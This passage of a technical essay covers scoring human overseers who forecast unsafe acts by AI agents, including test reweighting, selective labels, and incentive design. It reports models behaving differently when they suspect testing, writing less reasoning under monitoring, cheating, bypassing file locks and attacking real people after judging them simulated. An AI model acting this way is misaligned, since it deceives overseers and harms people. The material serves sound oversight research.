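An enriched set distorts the scores, however. Suppose half the runs in a test are unsafe, compared with 1% in live use. An alarmist forecasts a 90% chance of an unsafe act on every unsafe run and 40% on every safe one. A calmer colleague forecasts 40% on the unsafe runs and 1% on the safe ones. The alarmist gets the better (lower) Brier score on the test, 0.085 against 0.18. But in live use, the alarmist would forecast a 40% chance of an unsafe act on the 99 of every 100 runs that are safe.

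To correct for this, the evaluator weights the runs so that safe and unsafe ones count in proportion to their real frequency. If π is the live base rate of unsafe runs and s is the share of test runs that are unsafe, each unsafe run gets a weight of π/s and each safe run gets (1 − π)/(1 − s). In this example the weights are 0.02 and 1.98. The alarmist's weighted score is 0.159 and the colleague's is 0.0037. Always forecasting 1% would score 0.0099.

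Safe runs may need different weights too. An evaluator might fill half of the safe sample with runs in which the agent met a lock and stopped, because these are the hardest to tell from unsafe runs. If such runs make up 5% of safe live runs, each should get 0.1 times the usual safe weight, and every other safe run should get 1.9 times the usual weight. The evaluator therefore has to record how each run was selected.

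Weighting can't make up for runs that had no chance of being selected. Anthropic's first scan, an AI-driven search of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of the four incidents. The fourth turned up in August, in a set of transcripts that the scan hadn't covered, from runs that also had internet access. If a monitor supplies all the unsafe runs, the test can't measure how well overseers spot what the monitor misses. Adding a random sample of runs that the monitor passed, and reading them carefully, gives such cases a chance to appear.

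The test also needs many safe runs. An overseer who raises no false alarms on 100 safe runs could still have a false-alarm rate of 3%, which in live use would mean about three false alarms for every unsafe act. A thousand safe runs without a false alarm would lower that limit to 0.3%.

#### Adjusting the forecasts

An overseer who knows that half the test runs are unsafe should give much higher forecasts than they would at work. Bayes' rule converts one into the other:

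live odds = test odds × [π/(1 − π)] / [s/(1 − s)].

A forecast of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. If half the test cases are unsafe, the base-rate odds in the test are 1 to 1, so adjusting the forecast to a live base rate of 1% gives odds of 4 × 1/99, or a probability of about 4%.

| Forecast in a half-unsafe test | Live base rate 1% | Live base rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.25% | 0.025% |
| 50% | 1% | 0.1% |
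| 80% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 95% | 16% | 1.9% |
| 99% | 50% | 9% |

With a live base rate of 1% and an action threshold of one in thirty, only test forecasts above 77% would justify a pause.

The evaluator adjusts the forecasts, then scores them with the weights. If the evaluator only applied the weights, a well-calibrated overseer would seem to greatly overestimate the risk, because their 80% forecasts would appear to come true 4% of the time. The same overseer would seem to greatly underestimate it if the evaluator only adjusted the forecasts, since 80% of the runs with an adjusted forecast of 4% are unsafe in the test. AUC can be computed without either correction because it doesn't depend on the share of unsafe runs.

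Overseers need to be told what share of runs to assume are unsafe. Otherwise, some will assume that unsafe acts are as rare as usual and others that the test is full of them, and no single formula will adjust both groups' forecasts correctly. Asking overseers to pretend that only 1% of runs are unsafe would remove the need for an adjustment, but they will probably find that hard if they keep seeing unsafe runs. It is simpler to tell them the true share of unsafe runs in the test and convert their forecasts afterward.

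The conversion assumes that the safe and unsafe runs in the test each resemble their live counterparts. If the evaluator picked the most blatant misbehaviour on file, an 80% forecast in the test will correspond to a lower live probability than the table shows.

### Estimating the live base rate

Both corrections require a live base rate, which may be unknown because the act is so rare. Jones and colleagues show how to get more information from a small test. For each query, they obtain an elicitation probability, which is the chance that the query produces the bad behaviour, by running the query many times or reading the probability directly from the model. A query that doesn't produce the behaviour in one try may still produce it once in a thousand tries.

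They then estimate how much riskier the riskiest query becomes as the sample grows. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 0.01% and the riskiest in 1,000 has 0.1%. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 9.2 and 6.9, a drop of a quarter. They assume that each further tenfold increase in queries brings the same proportional drop, and they estimate its size from the ten riskiest queries in the test. The next two values would be 5.2 and 3.9, so the riskiest query in 10,000 should have a probability of about 0.6%, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 2%.

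Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten, compared with 72% across all sample sizes. They underestimated the risk 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries did so 72% of the time. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is. The method can also combine measured and predicted probabilities to estimate the chance that at least one of many queries goes wrong, which can be high even if no single query is very risky.

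This is less certain to work for long agent runs. The experiments on misaligned actions used multiple-choice questions, and the researchers warn that a model's answers to these might not match its behaviour on open-ended prompts. They also drew the test and deployment queries from the same source. For agents, the nearest equivalent would be to rerun many prefixes many times, which would take much more compute.

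Evaluators sometimes search for prompts that make a model misbehave. Jones and colleagues point out that such a search can find failures too rare to occur in practice. Evaluators can add these cases to an enriched set to test discrimination, but nobody knows what weight to give them.

If the base rate remains uncertain, the evaluator should score the overseers at both ends of the plausible range. Suppose a pause is justified when the chance of an unsafe act is at least one in thirty. An 80% forecast, made in a test where half the cases are unsafe, would then justify a pause if the base rate were 1%, but not if it were 0.1%.

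### Scoring only the runs that went wrong

After an incident, managers want to know who predicted it, as people do in other fields. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila in 2009, for example, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of involuntary manslaughter. The scientists were acquitted on appeal. Lerch and colleagues use the case to introduce what they call the forecaster's dilemma, which is that if people judge forecasts only after a disaster, always predicting disaster is a winning strategy.

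When the evaluator scores only unsafe runs, the Brier score for a forecast q is always (1 − q)², so an overseer who forecasts 100% for every run gets a perfect score of 0. Overseer B is almost perfectly calibrated but gave the 20 unsafe runs an average forecast of only 12%, which would look like negligence in an incident review.

Lerch and colleagues demonstrated the effect by simulating 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a predictable part and a larger random part. The ideal forecaster knew the predictable part. An "extremist" knew it too but always added 2.5, or 2.5 times the standard deviation of the outcomes. Across all outcomes, the extremist's mean squared error was 6.96, against 0.67 for the ideal forecaster. On the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist's error was lower, at 1.61 against 2.12. The same reversal occurred when full probability forecasts were graded by the log score. It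 disappeared only when the predictable part was large compared with the random part. That is unlikely to be true of an agent early in a run.

The dilemma is an extreme case of what happens in an enriched set. Suppose an evaluator multiplies a proper score by w₁ when the act happens and by w₀ when it doesn't. An overseer who believes the probability is p then gets the best expected score by reporting

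w₁p / (w₁p + w₀(1 − p)).

If only unsafe runs count, the weight on safe runs (w₀) is zero and the best report is always 100%. If half the test runs are unsafe but only 1% of live runs are, the test weights unsafe runs, relative to safe ones, about 100 times as heavily as live use would. An overseer who believes the live risk is 3.9% then scores best by reporting 80%, which is the base-rate adjustment in reverse. Reweighting the cases to match their live frequency removes this incentive to overstate the risk.

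*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) explains why exaggerating a warning is so attractive to forecasters. Nobody evaluates the warning if the event doesn't happen, but the forecaster gets credit if it does. A manager reviewing an incident can avoid this problem by checking all the overseer's forecasts on similar runs, including those that ended well.

An evaluator can safely sort runs by the forecast instead of the outcome, because the overseer made the forecast before anyone knew the result. For example, the evaluator can check every run in which the overseer gave an unsafe act more than a 10% chance. An evaluator who cares mainly about high-risk runs can also use a score that emphasises the relevant action thresholds. In the simulation, the ideal forecaster ranked first again under proper scores that emphasised extreme outcomes.

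### The prevalence effect

Overseers may also behave differently when unsafe acts are rare. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search images for a target and varied how often one was present. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when 1% did. This "prevalence effect" has also appeared in trained radiologists and airport security officers, who search for rare targets at work. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports three or four cancers per 1,000 women screened in North America.

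When targets are rare, people seem to become more reluctant to report them, not worse at recognising them. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People demanded much more evidence before reporting a target when targets were rare, a shift of about 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell targets from distractors did not change reliably. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies reported the largest effects and the researchers could obtain usable data for fewer than half of the eligible comparisons.

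Part of this shift is reasonable, since the same suspicious command deserves a lower forecast where trouble is rare. But people may not lower their forecasts by the amount Bayes' rule requires, and they may read less carefully. So an enriched test can show whether an overseer is able to distinguish dangerous runs, but not what the same person will forecast after a month of harmless ones. The experiments used images, so the size of the effect for transcripts is unknown.

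Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, presumably because they kept hearing that there had been nothing to find. Summaries after a block of trials had no reliable effect, but that result comes from six estimates in one publication. An organisation that wants its overseers to learn from outcomes might try a weekly summary before instant feedback.

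When one category becomes rare, people who sort items without feedback can start to include cases they would once have left out. This could affect the people who settle outcomes as well as those who forecast them. A labeller who has seen no real violation for weeks may begin to count trivial ones, so the evaluator should mix some already settled transcripts into the labeller's pile and check that the answers stay the same.

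### Inserting test transcripts into real work

Airports test screeners on the job with Threat Image Projection, which adds a fake gun or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. A screener who spots it learns at once that it was a test. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that many countries require the system, and that screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training.

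Becker and colleagues tested whether such insertions also make people better at finding real targets. Volunteers looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. Adding 50 displays that all contained a T, each followed by feedback, raised the share of real targets volunteers found, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. In a later experiment that tracked eye movements, people found 75.6% of the real targets with the insertions and 68.0% without them.

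The benefit did not extend to other kinds of target. When people were looking for both Ts and Os but every inserted target was a T, they got no better at finding Os. Eye tracking showed that they didn't inspect more of the display but looked earlier at letters that resembled the inserted targets, which may explain the result. If an organisation inserts only transcripts in which an agent breaks a file lock, its overseers may learn to look for broken locks and remain as likely as before to miss a leaked password.

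Other studies are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce the prevalence effect. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted test cases did not improve detection beyond what two readers achieved.

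For measurement, a major advantage of inserted transcripts over an enriched test is that overseers see them at their normal pace, among harmless runs, without knowing which are which. The evaluator can compare overseers on identical cases under working conditions and check whether the probabilities an overseer assigns to them fall during a shift.

The evaluator should insert safe prefixes along with unsafe ones, since otherwise anyone who recognises an insertion will know how it ends, and should score insertions separately from live runs. If the live rate is 0.1% and the evaluator adds one unsafe transcript per 100, overseers will see about eleven times as many unsafe runs as the agent produces. Their forecasts may rise to match, which would distort decisions based on them. The forecasting question should be explicitly about the agent's real rate, and the evaluator should check whether live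 forecasts rise once the insertions begin.

Inserted transcripts can't be used to measure how often the agent misbehaves, or how well overseers would do on a kind of unsafe act that nobody has thought to insert. Measuring any one overseer this way also takes a long time. If 1% of transcripts are unsafe insertions, an overseer who reads 1,000 transcripts a month would see ten. Someone who misses three of them could have a true miss rate anywhere between 11% and 60%, so failing a monthly pass mark would mostly reflect bad luck.

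### Whether the agent behaves normally in a test

Even a perfectly weighted test will mislead if the agent acts differently because it suspects it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. In 96% of runs in one of the institute's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they knew they were being monitored, which would leave an overseer with less to read.

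A model can consider that it might be in a test without changing what it does. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, in which a judge looked for signs inside the model that its awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. The judge found them in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. As cheema points out, Anthropic says little about whether those choices made the model look safer or more dangerous, or by how much.

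A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly reduce cheating. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude models a task that tempted them to cheat. Telling the models, in one added sentence, that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%, but the older Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and few real tests are labelled so openly. Still, an evaluator who took Fable 5.2's base rate from the labelled version would have underestimated its cheating in the unlabelled one by a factor of about five.

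Suspecting that it is in a simulation can also make a model behave worse. AISI investigated after Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during a cybersecurity test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in replications that the model frequently decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It often attacked even when, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating unsafe acts as important evidence even when the model believes it is in a simulation. An evaluator who threw out those runs as unrealistic would lose some of the most useful cases in the test.

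More realistic tests help to some extent. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab, and found no confirmed case. For work of this kind, AISI built a simulated coding environment that made models much less likely to consider that they were being tested. Its researchers also ran the simulation with summaries of tasks their own staff had given to a coding agent, which let them separate suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the surroundings. Starting from real usage, as OpenAI's deployment simulation also does, would suit a test of overseers too, because it makes the agent's behaviour and the transcripts more like what overseers will see at work.

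The evaluator should report how many prefixes contain a remark by the agent about being tested, and score those runs both separately and with the rest. Scoring them separately doesn't recreate the forecaster's dilemma, because the remark came before the overseer's forecast. It also helps to compare test and live runs on a minor fault that is common enough to count in both, such as unrequested edits. If agents make such edits in 2% of test runs and 10% of live ones, the base rate of serious acts estimated from that test is probably too low.

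## Scoring forecasts that trigger intervention or reward

When a team acts on an overseer's forecasts, it loses some of the evidence it needs to judge them. If it stops every run that the overseer gives more than a 50% chance of ending in an unsafe act, it can't find out how often those runs would have ended in one. Overseers may also distort their forecasts when a bonus or reprimand depends on them.

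### Runs that nobody allowed to finish

Suppose overseers E and F each watch 1,000 similar runs, and the team stops any run for which the overseer forecasts an unsafe act with probability above 50%. In each set, 40 runs would end in an unsafe act if nobody intervened. E forecasts 60% for 50 runs, F forecasts 60% for 400, and both forecast 1% for the rest.

| | Overseer E | Overseer F |
|---|---|---|
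| Runs stopped after a 60% forecast | 50 | 400 |
| Stopped runs that would have ended in an unsafe act | 30 | 35 |
| Runs finished after a 1% forecast | 950 | 600 |
| Finished runs that ended in an unsafe act | 10 | 5 |
| Brier score if every run had finished | 0.022 | 0.142 |
| Brier score on finished runs only | 0.0104 | 0.0083 |

E's high forecasts were exactly right, and F's were about seven times too high. But the team can calculate only the last row, where F does slightly better because F's many alarms removed more unsafe runs. Both overseers have an AUC of 0.50 on the finished runs because those runs all received the same forecast. If every run had finished, E's AUC would have been 0.86.

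The team could record the stopped runs as safe, since the unsafe act never happened. E's Brier score would then be 0.028, while someone who forecast 1% for all of E's runs without reading a transcript would get a better score of 0.010. Recording the stopped runs as unsafe is no better, because F could then raise every 60% forecast to 100% and score 0.005, much better than E's 0.018.

Lakkaraju and colleagues named this the selective labels problem in 2017. Their example in *The Selective Labels Problem* is bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would fail to appear only if the judge releases them. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the same difficulty arises for AI tools that advise judges and doctors, because the available data come from the decision system the tools are meant to improve.

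Collecting more finished runs won't help. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that a model retrained only on the cases it let through can end up as far from the right model as the range of possible models allows. Likewise, a manager who recalibrated E on finished runs would learn nothing about what a 60% forecast from E means.

Statisticians often correct for missing cases by giving extra weight to observed cases that resemble them. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, explain that such corrections often fail here, even when the records contain all the relevant information. For example, if a rule stops every run with a forecast above 50%, there are no finished runs with a 60% forecast to reweight. They propose filling some of the gaps using the consistency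 of experts' decisions. This is risky when testing overseers because it assumes that people who agree are right.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact estimates by assuming that every kind of case has some chance of being observed and that the recorded information accounts for which cases were observed. It gives only partial answers when the decision-maker used information missing from the records. An oversight team has this problem if an engineer acts on a hunch to stop some of the runs rated 40%. The remaining 40% runs may then be safer than the stopped ones, so the team should log every stop and the reason for it.

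Even without the missing outcomes, the team can calculate the best and worst scores each overseer could have. E's Brier score is between 0.018 and 0.028, depending on how many of the 50 stopped runs would have ended in an unsafe act, and F's is between 0.069 and 0.149. E is therefore better, whatever would have happened. But E beats a constant base-rate forecast only if at least 16 of the stopped runs would have ended in an unsafe act, and the team can't tell from these ranges whether that many would have.

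Outside knowledge can narrow the ranges. Valdrighi and colleagues set an interval for each missing outcome's probability and train their model against the worst case within it. The trained model gets closer to the right model as the interval shrinks. If earlier runs that nobody stopped suggest that between 40% and 80% of runs like E's 50 go wrong, E beats the constant forecast throughout that interval.

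### Forecasts that change the outcome

Suppose a team stops any run that an overseer says has more than a 50% chance of ending in an unsafe act. The overseer believes that a run has a 60% chance of ending that way if nobody intervenes. If they report more than 50%, the team stops the run and the act can't happen. If they report 50% or less, the run continues and the chance is 60%, so no number they report will match the true chance. If the team scores them on what happens, they get their best expected Brier score by reporting exactly 50%, which leaves the agent running.

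Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term "performative prediction" in 2020 for predictions that change what they predict. As Valdrighi and colleagues explain, Perdomo's group showed that repeated retraining can lead to a stable model, one that best predicts the outcomes that result from its own use. The result requires that a small change in the model have only a small effect on those outcomes. A rule that stops the agent whenever the forecast exceeds 50% doesn't meet that condition. If the agent would otherwise have a 60% chance of acting, raising the forecast from 50% to 51% cuts that chance to zero.

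The remedy is to ask for the probability that the act would happen if nobody intervened. Medical risk models have a similar ambiguity. Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia (2021), in *Treatment Drop-in*, point out that doctors who treat high-risk patients implicitly read a model's output as the risk without treatment. But some patients in the model's training data began treatment between the prediction and the outcome, so the model may understate that risk. *Prediction meets causal inference* (van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues, 2020) uses the word "predictimand" for the precise risk that a model should predict when treatment is involved.

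If an overseer forecasts a 1% chance of unsafe behavior and an automatic guard blocks the agent twenty steps later, the evaluator should treat the run as stopped. Recording it as safe would make the forecast look better than it was.

A team that starts acting on its overseers' forecasts can also misread a drop in their scores. Suppose the team records E's forecasts for a month without using them, then starts using them to stop runs. If it counts stopped runs as safe, E's AUC drops from 0.86 to 0.47 because the 30 unsafe runs that E identified now end harmlessly, even though E is no worse at forecasting.

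van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, work out when such a change means benefit and when it means harm. If doctors used to treat nobody and now treat the patients at high risk, a lower AUC means that the treatment is helping, and a higher one means that it is doing harm. If they used to treat everybody, the signs reverse. These results assume a very simple setting, in which the model uses one yes-or-no feature and the earlier policy was the same for every patient.

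"When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies" gives an example involving radiotherapy for patients near the end of life. A hospital wants to treat fewer people, so it uses a model to select those likely to live longest. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner, and the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so these patients now die even sooner, and the model still distinguishes well between patients who die sooner and those who live longer. Similarly, if a team responded to high forecasts of misbehaviour by removing an agent's permissions, and the agent reacted by working around the new restrictions, the forecasts could score well even though the intervention had made the agent's behaviour worse.

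Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, its use changed either no decisions or only decisions that made no difference to outcomes. When the team acts on E's 60% forecasts, the rate of unsafe acts in those runs should fall far below 60%.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomised trial to find out whether using the forecasts helps. An organisation would give forecasts to randomly chosen teams, withhold them from the others, and compare the harm and lost time in the two groups. This measures the value of the whole arrangement, including how well people respond to warnings, but not the accuracy of the forecasts.

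### Continuing a sample of stopped runs

If overseers forecast what would happen without intervention, scoring them requires outcomes that intervention prevented. This also creates a new incentive problem, because a forecaster who makes predictions conditional on an action can misreport them to influence which action someone takes (*Joint Scoring Rules*, 2024). Suppose stopped runs go unscored and an overseer believes that a run has a 45% chance of going wrong. They expect a Brier score of about 0.25 if they report this honestly, but they can keep the run off their record by reporting 51% and getting it stopped.

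*Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues) describes a manager who will hire whichever of two developers seems more likely to finish a project on time. The current estimates are 60% for developer A and 80% for developer B, and the manager pays experts for improving the estimate for the person hired. One expert believes the true figures are 70% for A and 80% for B. If the expert is honest, the manager hires B and the expert earns nothing, because the estimate for B was already right. By claiming that B is incompetent, the expert can get the manager to hire A and pay for the improvement to A's estimate.

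Othman and Sandholm identified this problem in 2010 and showed that a decision-maker who always takes the best-looking action can't give experts in such a market the right incentives. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, prove a more general result for these markets. Experts have a strict incentive to be honest about every action only if every action has some chance of being taken, because they have no reason to be accurate about one that nobody will ever try. The decision-maker can then take any strictly proper score and divide it by the probability of the action taken. If that probability is φ and the ordinary score is S, the expected contribution to the expert's total is

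φ × S/φ = S,

which is the same as if the decision-maker had tested every action.

They compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. Students will neglect the questions that the assistant is unlikely to pick. But if the assistant might pick any question, and divides the mark on the chosen question by the chance of picking it, each question matters equally to a student's expected grade.

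In a decision market, the decision-maker must sometimes take an action that looks bad. An oversight team can avoid this by stopping every dangerous run in the real environment and continuing copies of some of those runs in a simulation.

Suppose E watches 20,000 runs with the same proportions as before. The team stops 1,000 and draws 50 of them at random to continue in simulation, so each stopped run has a 5% chance of selection. Thirty of the 50 end in an unsafe act. Each continued run stands for 20 stopped ones, so the squared errors add up as follows:

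- finished runs: 200 × 0.99² + 18,800 × 0.01² = 197.9
- continued runs: 20 × (30 × 0.4² + 20 × 0.6²) = 240

Dividing the total of 437.9 by all 20,000 runs gives a Brier score of 0.022, the same as if every run had finished. Without the weights, the score over the 19,050 runs with known outcomes would be 0.011. E also can't gain by raising a 45% forecast above the threshold, because a one-in-twenty chance of a penalty 20 times as large gives the same expected penalty.

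#### High variance

The weights make the score depend heavily on a few runs. If E had watched only 1,000 runs and the team had given each of the 50 stopped runs an independent 5% chance of continuing, 2.5 would have continued on average, with an 8% chance that none did. The standard error of E's score from this sampling alone would be 0.008, about half of E's true advantage over a constant base-rate forecast.

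With 20,000 runs and separate draws, the standard error falls to 0.0018. Drawing exactly 50 of the 1,000 stopped runs, as in the example, reduces it to 0.0007, because the number of continued runs no longer varies. Even then, 30 unsafe acts in 50 runs are compatible with a true rate from 46% to 72%, so they are only weak evidence of whether E's 60% should have been 50%.

The log score makes this worse. A single run that was forecast as 99% likely to be unsafe but turned out safe would, with a weight of 20, add 92 to the total. That is as much as 20 unsafe acts that each followed a 1% forecast. Chen and colleagues show in their work on decision markets that the worst-case loss grows without limit as the probability of taking an action approaches zero. Continuing stopped runs in simulation harms nobody, so only the cost justifies continuing as few as 5% of them. A team that stops 50 runs a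 month could continue them all and would then need no weights.

#### Simulations that differ from the real setting

Weighting can't correct a wrong outcome. Suppose the agent recognises the simulation and acts safely in a quarter of the runs in which it would really have acted unsafely. The measured rate would then be 45%, and E's accurate 60% forecasts would look too high. A larger sample would make the evaluator more confident in the wrong rate.

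The team can check the simulation against runs that the team didn't stop. It can copy some of those runs at the point of the forecast, continue the copies in simulation, and compare how often unsafe acts occur in the originals and the copies. Runs with forecasts of 20% to 50% are the most useful for this, because unsafe acts are common enough in them to count.

The team needs no simulation if the definition of the unsafe act includes attempts and the attempt is a recognisable command, such as unlocking a file. The agent can continue in the real environment with that command blocked, and the evaluator sees whether it tries. This works only if the block is reliable and nothing else the agent might do in the meantime would cause serious harm.

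#### Paying for results instead

*Decision Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld and Conitzer) studies experts who recommend an action and predict its outcome for a decision-maker who always follows the recommendation. Scoring the prediction with the Brier score leads experts to recommend the action whose outcome is easiest to predict. An overseer scored this way would recommend stopping every run, because the outcome of a stopped run is known in advance.

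Oesterheld and Conitzer find that the right incentive is a share in the decision-maker's results. For example, an oversight team could pay a bonus that shrinks as more time is lost to pauses and unsafe acts. Overseers would then want to recommend the best action, and nobody would have to randomise. But Oesterheld and Conitzer also show that such a scheme can reward honest reporting only of the recommended action's expected value. Stopping a run has the same value whether its chance of going wrong was 40% or 90%, so the overseer has no incentive to distinguish the two. The scheme therefore suits a team that wants good decisions, but getting accurate probabilities still requires letting some runs continue that would otherwise be stopped.

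### Prizes for the best forecaster

A proper scoring rule rewards honesty when forecasters want the best expected score, but in a contest they want to beat everyone else. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of one forecaster who believes an event has an 80% chance and another who believes it has a 90% chance. If both are honest, the first forecaster wins only if the event doesn't happen, which they think is 20% likely. If they report more than 90% instead, they win whenever it does happen, which they think is 80% likely. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) showed that forecasters who care about their rank typically want to report more extreme probabilities than they believe.

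Competitors do this in practice. In 2017, Andrew Landgraf won a contest run by the data science company Kaggle to predict American college basketball games. Landgraf modelled both the games and the other competitors' likely entries, then looked for "the submission with the highest chance of finishing with a prize".

When unsafe acts are rare, overseers competing for a prize for the best score are tempted to report zero. Suppose ten overseers all correctly believe that each of 50 runs has a 2% chance of ending in an unsafe act. If they all report 2%, each has a one-in-ten chance of the prize. If one instead reports 0% for every run, that overseer wins whenever no unsafe act occurs, which has a 36% chance. If another reports 5% for every run, that overseer wins whenever two or more occur, which has a 26% chance. The eight who still report 2% then have less than a 5% chance each. Switching to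 the log score doesn't help, even with forecasts limited to at least 0.1%, because the prize still goes to the overseer whose forecasts are closest to the observed rate.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a fixed rule for choosing the winner can give everyone a strict incentive to be honest. Their solution is a lottery in which a better score buys a better chance of winning. For two forecasters, with each score equal to one minus the Brier score, the first forecaster's chance is

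½ × (1 + own score − rival's score).

In the example of the 80% and 90% forecasters, the first expects to win 50.5% of the time by reporting honestly and 48.5% of the time by reporting 100%. A second version of the method handles several events by holding a lottery for each and giving the prize to whoever wins the most. As the number of events grows, the most accurate forecaster's chance of winning the prize approaches 100%.

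When acts are rare, the better forecaster's chance of winning the most lotteries approaches certainty very slowly as runs accumulate. Overseer B's Brier score was 0.0021 better than overseer A's, who gave every run a 2% chance. That advantage would give B a 50.1% chance of winning each lottery, and only about a 53% chance of winning the most lotteries over 1,000 runs. The second version also assumes that the outcomes of runs are independent, which is false when many runs share a fault.

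A better remedy for an oversight team is to pay overseers for their own scores at a fixed rate, with no prize for coming first. If the employer has a fixed budget, it can base each person's bonus on the difference between their score and their colleagues' average, as Kilgour and Gerchak proposed in 2004. These differences add up to zero, so the total cost doesn't depend on how well people forecast.

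### Bonuses and the pull towards 50%

Fixed-rate payments can distort the forecasts of people who dislike risk. Suppose a bonus is $100 times one minus the Brier score, and an overseer believes that a run has a 20% chance of going wrong. An honest forecast pays $96 if the run ends safely and $36 if it doesn't, for an average of $84. A forecast of 50% pays $75 either way. Some people will forecast 50% to get the certain $75, or move their forecast part of the way towards 50%.

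*The Binarized Scoring Rule*, by Hossain and Okui, describes a way to reward honest forecasts whatever the forecaster's attitude to risk. The forecaster wins a fixed prize if their error is smaller than a randomly chosen number, so a more accurate forecast raises the chance of winning rather than the size of the prize. A forecaster who wants the best chance of winning should therefore report honestly.

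But people given this incentive still misreport. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) told students the probability that a red urn had been chosen and then asked them to report it. All the students heard that honest reports would give them the best chance of winning an $8 prize. When they could also see how each possible report would affect that chance, 41.5% of their reports were wrong, compared with 21.7% when they couldn't. Another group started without those numbers but saw their chances of winning after each round, and its share of wrong reports rose from 21.7% to 34.2%.

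The errors tended towards 50%. When the true probability wasn't 50%, students who saw the numbers shifted 28% of their reports towards 50%, compared with 6% for students who didn't. *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* reanalysed the data and confirmed this shift. Students' attitudes to risk, which Danz and colleagues measured separately, did not predict who misreported. A calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning removed the shift towards 50%, although about a third of reports were still wrong.

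One likely reason is that exaggerating seems to risk little for a large possible gain. If an overseer believes an act has a 1% chance but reports 11%, their chance of the prize rises from 2% to 21% if the act happens and falls from 99.99% to 98.79% if it doesn't. Overall, the exaggeration lowers their chance of winning by one percentage point. It also moves the forecast from well below an action threshold of one in thirty to well above it. Danz and colleagues tested only probabilities between 20% and 80%, so the size of the effect for rare acts is unknown.

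The simplest remedy is to tell overseers truthfully that honest forecasts serve them best, and to show the payoff table to anyone who asks. Only one of the 60 students who didn't see the numbers asked for them. Since people also learn from their payments, the employer should occasionally ask a question with a known answer, such as the chance of drawing a red ball from a described urn, and check whether the answers drift towards 50%. The employer may not need a bonus at all. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* summarises an online comparison by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, who found that complicated incentives don't always produce better data than simply asking.

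### Blame for misses

Reprimands can distort forecasts even when an employer offers no bonus. Suppose a team continues every stopped run, so that every forecast gets a Brier score, but reprimands an overseer whenever a run they let through ends in an unsafe act. Suppose also that the overseer dislikes a reprimand as much as the worst possible Brier score, which is 1.

If the team stops runs when the forecast risk reaches one in thirty, an honest forecast of 1% lets the run continue and leaves the overseer with an expected reprimand of 0.01. Reporting 3.4% would stop the run, remove that risk, and worsen the expected Brier score by only (0.034 − 0.01)², or about 0.0006. The overseer does better by exaggerating on every run with more than about a 0.1% chance of an unsafe act, so the team would stop runs with as little as one-thirtieth of the risk its threshold allows.

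The employer can remove this incentive by also penalizing needless pauses, weighted against missed bypasses in the ratio that the threshold implies. In the earlier example, a missed bypass wastes 290 minutes and a needless pause wastes ten. If the employer penalizes the overseer by those amounts, the average penalty on a run with a 1% chance of a bypass is 2.9 minutes for letting it continue and 9.9 for pausing it, so the overseer has no reason to exaggerate. Both penalties require knowing which pauses were needless, which is another reason to continue stopped runs.

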